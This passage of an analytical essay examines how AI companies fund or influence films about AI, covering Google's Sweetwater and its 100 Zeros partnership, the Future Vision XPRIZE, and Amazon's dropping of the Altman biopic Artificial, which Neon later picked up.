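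Michael Keaton directed the first film, *Sweetwater*, and stars as a man who visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother. Keaton's son, Sean Douglas, wrote the script. Google commissioned the film with Range, and Google's AI researchers also advised on how such a hologram could plausibly work, according to Infobae's *Google ingresa en Hollywood con una misión* (2026).

*Sweetwater* isn't a simple advertisement. Wong and Lee (2025) point out in *Google-Backed Film Presents a Softer AI* that Google's AI products don't appear in it. An obsessed fan apparently built the slightly glitchy hologram, and the son has to face grief he has avoided. But a funder who wants a gentler image of AI can get most of it from the choice of subject, because a story about a man mourning his mother has little room for a machine that escapes its makers' control.

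Google's announcements name the writers and producers of its films but don't explain who has the final say over a script. They also show that Range receives filmmakers' ideas, represents the writers of both *Sweetwater* and the second film, *Lucid*, and employs a producer who works on both. A writer who wanted a bleaker ending might therefore seek advice from a manager whose employer is Google's partner.

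Few people have seen the resulting films. *Sweetwater* premiered at a small New York cinema, where its star and writer answered questions afterwards, according to Google's *AI on Screen premiere*. That December it played to likely Oscar voters, but it missed the shortlist for live-action shorts and had no streaming release planned, according to Book and Film Globe's *Google’s AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place*. *Lucid*, about a couple who try a device for sharing dreams, was still "coming soon" when *Sweetwater* premiered.

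*Sweetwater* is now part of a larger partnership between Google and Range called 100 Zeros. According to Infobae, the partnership aims to shape how technology, especially Google's, appears on screen, to try new kinds of entertainment, and to get to know people in Hollywood. One of its series, a dating show made to be watched on phones, follows a woman who films herself on a phone running Google's Android software. Jonathan Zepp, who is responsible for entertainment content at Google, says accurate portrayals of technology are in everyone's interest. Russell also wants accuracy, but a film he considered accurate would end with everyone suffocating.

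100 Zeros also supports the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for short films and trailers. Google asked entrants to imagine "an optimistic, technology-forward future" and invited them to use AI tools such as Flow, Google's filmmaking software. It promised to help the grand prize winner develop their three-minute entry further. Google's *Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted* (2026) announced the result on 28 September, less than three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

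These projects are some evidence against the charge that AI companies use fear as marketing. Google would have little reason to pay for cheerful stories if it thought that stories of doom sold its products, though other companies may judge this differently.

### *Artificial*, from Amazon to Neon

Amazon MGM Studios developed *Artificial*, a film about the days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired and then rehired Altman. It cost about $40 million. Luca Guadagnino directed it from a script by Simon Rich, and Andrew Garfield plays Altman.

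Amazon signed its partnership with OpenAI in late February 2026. On 19 June, *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* (Knapp, 2026) reported that the studio would no longer distribute *Artificial*. The film was in post-production and had reportedly had some test screenings. Amazon said the film would "be better served if it were released by a different studio", according to *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (ABC News, 2026).

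Netflix and Focus Features were among several possible buyers that turned down *Artificial*, according to *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'* (Loving, 2026). Neither company avoids AI as a subject, since Netflix had bought Gordon-Levitt's *2034* and Focus had released *The AI Doc* in March.

On 30 June the independent distributor Neon, which had released the Oscar winners *Parasite* and *Anora*, announced that it had bought the film after a bidding process. It would not disclose the price. Ten days later, mxdwn's *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial' Bypasses Fall Festival Circuit* (2026) cited unnamed sources saying that Neon had guaranteed no upfront payment. Neon would pay to advertise the film and release it in cinemas, while Amazon would absorb the cost of making it. Distributors can still bid against each other without offering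 an upfront payment, for example by competing on how much they will spend on advertising.

Either that report's headline was wrong about the festivals or the plan changed. *Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October, and Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, called it "Brilliant. And scary." As of early December, the film hadn't opened in cinemas. It opens in American cinemas on Christmas Day, a date Heath (2026) repeated in November in *New 'Artificial' trailer*. It opens in the UK and Ireland on 22 January 2027, according to Hibbs (2026) in *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*.

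### What the dates can't settle

Many people will infer that Amazon dropped *Artificial* to please OpenAI. The sums make this plausible, because the film's entire $40 million budget was less than 0.1% of Amazon's investment in OpenAI. An executive who feared that the film would damage the partnership could consider writing off the whole budget a cheap precaution.

The finished film is also harsh on Altman. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) describes Garfield's Altman as a manipulative Bond villain. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, compares the film to *The Wolf of Wall Street*, but with its "dirtbag party boy" in charge of humanity's future. Few companies would want to release a film that portrays a business partner this way.

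The evidence also fits an ordinary commercial decision. Amazon may have disliked the film or learned from the test screenings that audiences did. Netflix and Focus passed on the film although neither had invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and the script had reportedly been turned down earlier too. The reported terms of the sale are equally ambiguous. Amazon might have accepted them because it was desperate to get rid of the film, or because nobody offered more.

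Amazon knew from the start that the film was about Altman's dismissal. By June, however, Amazon had taken a large stake in OpenAI, and people could now see what Guadagnino had made. Before the deal, Amazon's interests were arguably opposed to OpenAI's, because it had already invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Amazon MGM's *Mercy*, which was in cinemas in January 2026, shows that the studio had no general objection to frightening films about AI. Its AI acts as "judge, jury and executioner" in Los Angeles (Michigan Public, 2026). However, the film came out before the OpenAI deal, and its AI is fictional, so there was no chief executive for the studio to offend.

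Infobae presents Amazon's decision to drop *Artificial* as an example of the technology industry's soft power. This may be right even if nobody at OpenAI mentioned the film to Amazon, because a studio executive can guess what a partner would dislike. A truthful denial from OpenAI would therefore not settle the matter. The studio's emails might settle it, and so might the film's test scores if they were excellent, because poor quality would then be an unlikely reason for dropping it.

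### The same tests for campaigners and companies

For each film, we can ask whether audiences could find out who paid for it, who controlled the script, and what would have happened if the funder had disliked its conclusion.

| Film | Disclosure | Control of the script | An unwelcome conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | The campaign put its name to the film | The campaigners | They would have had no reason to release it |
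| *Writing Doom* | The institute announced the prize | Shepherd, after advice from two readers | Probably no prize, but she could still have put the film online |
| *Sweetwater* | Google announced its role | Unclear, though Google and Range commissioned it | They could have rejected the script |
| *Artificial* | Amazon's investment was public | Unclear, though Amazon developed the film | Amazon gave it up, for whatever reason, and Neon took it |

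The campaigners were open about their role, partly because they wanted attention for their cause. Google also announced *Sweetwater* openly, but it sought no publicity for *Cuckoo*, a 2024 horror film it supported through 100 Zeros. SiliconANGLE reported that the only sign of Google's involvement was the name 100 Zeros in the credits. This hardly matters for a horror film that isn't about AI, but if the film had been about a helpful AI, viewers would have needed to recognise the name to know that Google had supported it.

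*Slaughterbots* had the least independent script of the four, since the people with the message made the film. Shepherd had much more freedom because the institute judged her work only after she had finished it. But a contest can still influence scripts. Entrants read what the sponsor believes, as Shepherd did when she copied a line from the web page, and people who disagree may not enter.

The Future Vision XPRIZE, Google's competition, works the same way with the opposite message. A writer could enter a film in which a superintelligence cures every disease, then change the last minute so that it kills everyone and send that version to a contest like the institute's. Neither sponsor would have to ask for a change. Both have reasons to prefer one ending, but only Google's preference also helps it sell products. The institute has a cause and donors who share it.

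A filmmaker's freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion depends heavily on the budget. Shepherd needed a room, some actors and a YouTube account, while Guadagnino had to find a distributor to put a $40 million film into cinemas. He was fortunate that Neon still wanted it after Netflix, Focus and others had turned it down. A director with a weaker reputation might not have found a distributor for the finished film, and other studios may now hesitate to start one about a company their owners do business with.

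AI companies are also starting to invest in the independent studios that such a director might approach. In June 2026, the month Amazon dropped *Artificial*, Google agreed to invest about $75 million in A24 as part of a research partnership with Google DeepMind, according to *Google invests $75 million in A24* (Constantin, 2026). The investment need not give Google any say over scripts, but A24 was the US distributor of *Ex Machina*, a film whose villain runs a search engine company.
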